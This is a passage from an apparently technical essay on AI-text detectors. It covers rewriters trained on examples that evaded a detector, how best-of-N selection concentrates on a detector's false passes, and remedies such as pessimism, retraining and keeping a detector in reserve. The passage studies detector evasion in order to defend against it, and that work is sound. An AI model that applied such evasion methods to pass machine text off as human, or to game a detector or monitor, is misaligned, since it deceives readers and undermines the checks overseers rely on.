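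A new rewriter was then trained on examples that had evaded the detector. Without further retraining, the detector caught 93.2% of the new rewriter's texts at its default threshold and all of them at a threshold with a 5% false positive rate. The rewriting also damaged the prose, and GPT-4o rated the rewritten version more fluent than the original only 14% of the time.

*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) provides a cleaner test. Its detectors were trained on news text altered by one paraphrasing model, then tested on text paraphrased by GPT-5.1. They did worse than on the paraphraser used in training, but AUROC stayed above 0.94, so robustness to one paraphraser can carry over to another. However, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can still have many misses at a strict threshold, and a paraphraser does not select for text that the detector misclassifies,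 as best-of-N does.

Human writers also use rewording tools. *Attacking Only Half the Data* applied the same modifications to human and machine text, and found that detection that seems to improve when only machine text is modified can drop sharply when human text is modified too. Masrour and colleagues measured false positives on unmodified human essays, so the rate may be higher for people who polish their own work with such a tool.

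### Keeping a detector in reserve

A detector that is not used in selection cannot reduce false passes, but it can help developers check whether another remedy works. It becomes less suitable for this each time they use its verdicts to choose between models or settings.

Suppose developers try 16 settings, run the reserved detector on 400 outputs from each and keep the setting with the highest pass rate. If about half of the outputs pass, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points from chance. Suppose also that the settings are equally good, but the detector's fixed mistakes shift their pass rates by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. On average, the selected setting then looks 6.2 points better than a typical one.

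A retest on new outputs removes only half of that false gain, the part due to luck. The other 3.1 points come back in every retest with the same detector, because they are its own false passes. **The reserved detector has become a selecting detector, with settings as the candidates instead of texts.**

The wear also builds up when developers consult the detector one question at a time. Each yes-or-no verdict can at most double the number of systems they might end up with. Suppose the test sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously misleading about any one system fixed in advance. For the system finally chosen, that chance could be as high as 0.3% after five verdicts and 10% after ten. The N-fold cap applies here with N equal to 2 to the power of the number of verdicts. This is a worst case, and MacDermott's point that validation data wears out slowly in practice applies here too.

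The other remedies all have settings to choose, and a reserved detector used to choose them no longer provides held-out evidence for the chosen setting. The same is true of the language-model judge or more expensive reward model whose labels Khalaf and colleagues suggest using to set the softness of selection. Yu and colleagues compared several strengths of caution on GSM8K, the same benchmark they used for their main result. The choice probably mattered little there, since strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 ended within a point of each other.

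### Fewer false passes or less concentration

The remedies differ in whether they correct the detector's mistakes or only limit how strongly selection favours them:

| Remedy | Makes false passes rarer | Limits concentration on them |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | No | Yes, loosely when λ is small |
| Pessimism | No | Yes, more tightly |
| Caution | No, but lowers the scores of unusual ones | Only for unusual ones |
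| Retraining | Yes, for modifications it handles | No |
| Reserved detector | No | No, but helps to measure both |

Stopping at the turning point limits concentration as well, while an ensemble reduces the errors that its members do not share.

Retraining and pessimism work well together because retraining reduces the share of false passes among a model's texts, while pessimism limits how much selection can multiply that share. Suppose that 1% of the texts are false passes, all with the top score. Best-of-256 returns one of them 92% of the time. Retraining that cuts their share to 0.4% lowers this rate only to 64%. Given enough candidates, pessimism with β = 0.2 holds the rate to at most 6% without retraining and 2.4% with it. However, pessimism also limits excellent texts to at most six times their original share.

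If the classifier detects machine authorship, every sample that passes is an error, because a model wrote all of them. Softer selection can at best reduce the pass rate to that of a single draw. Reducing it further requires a better detector.
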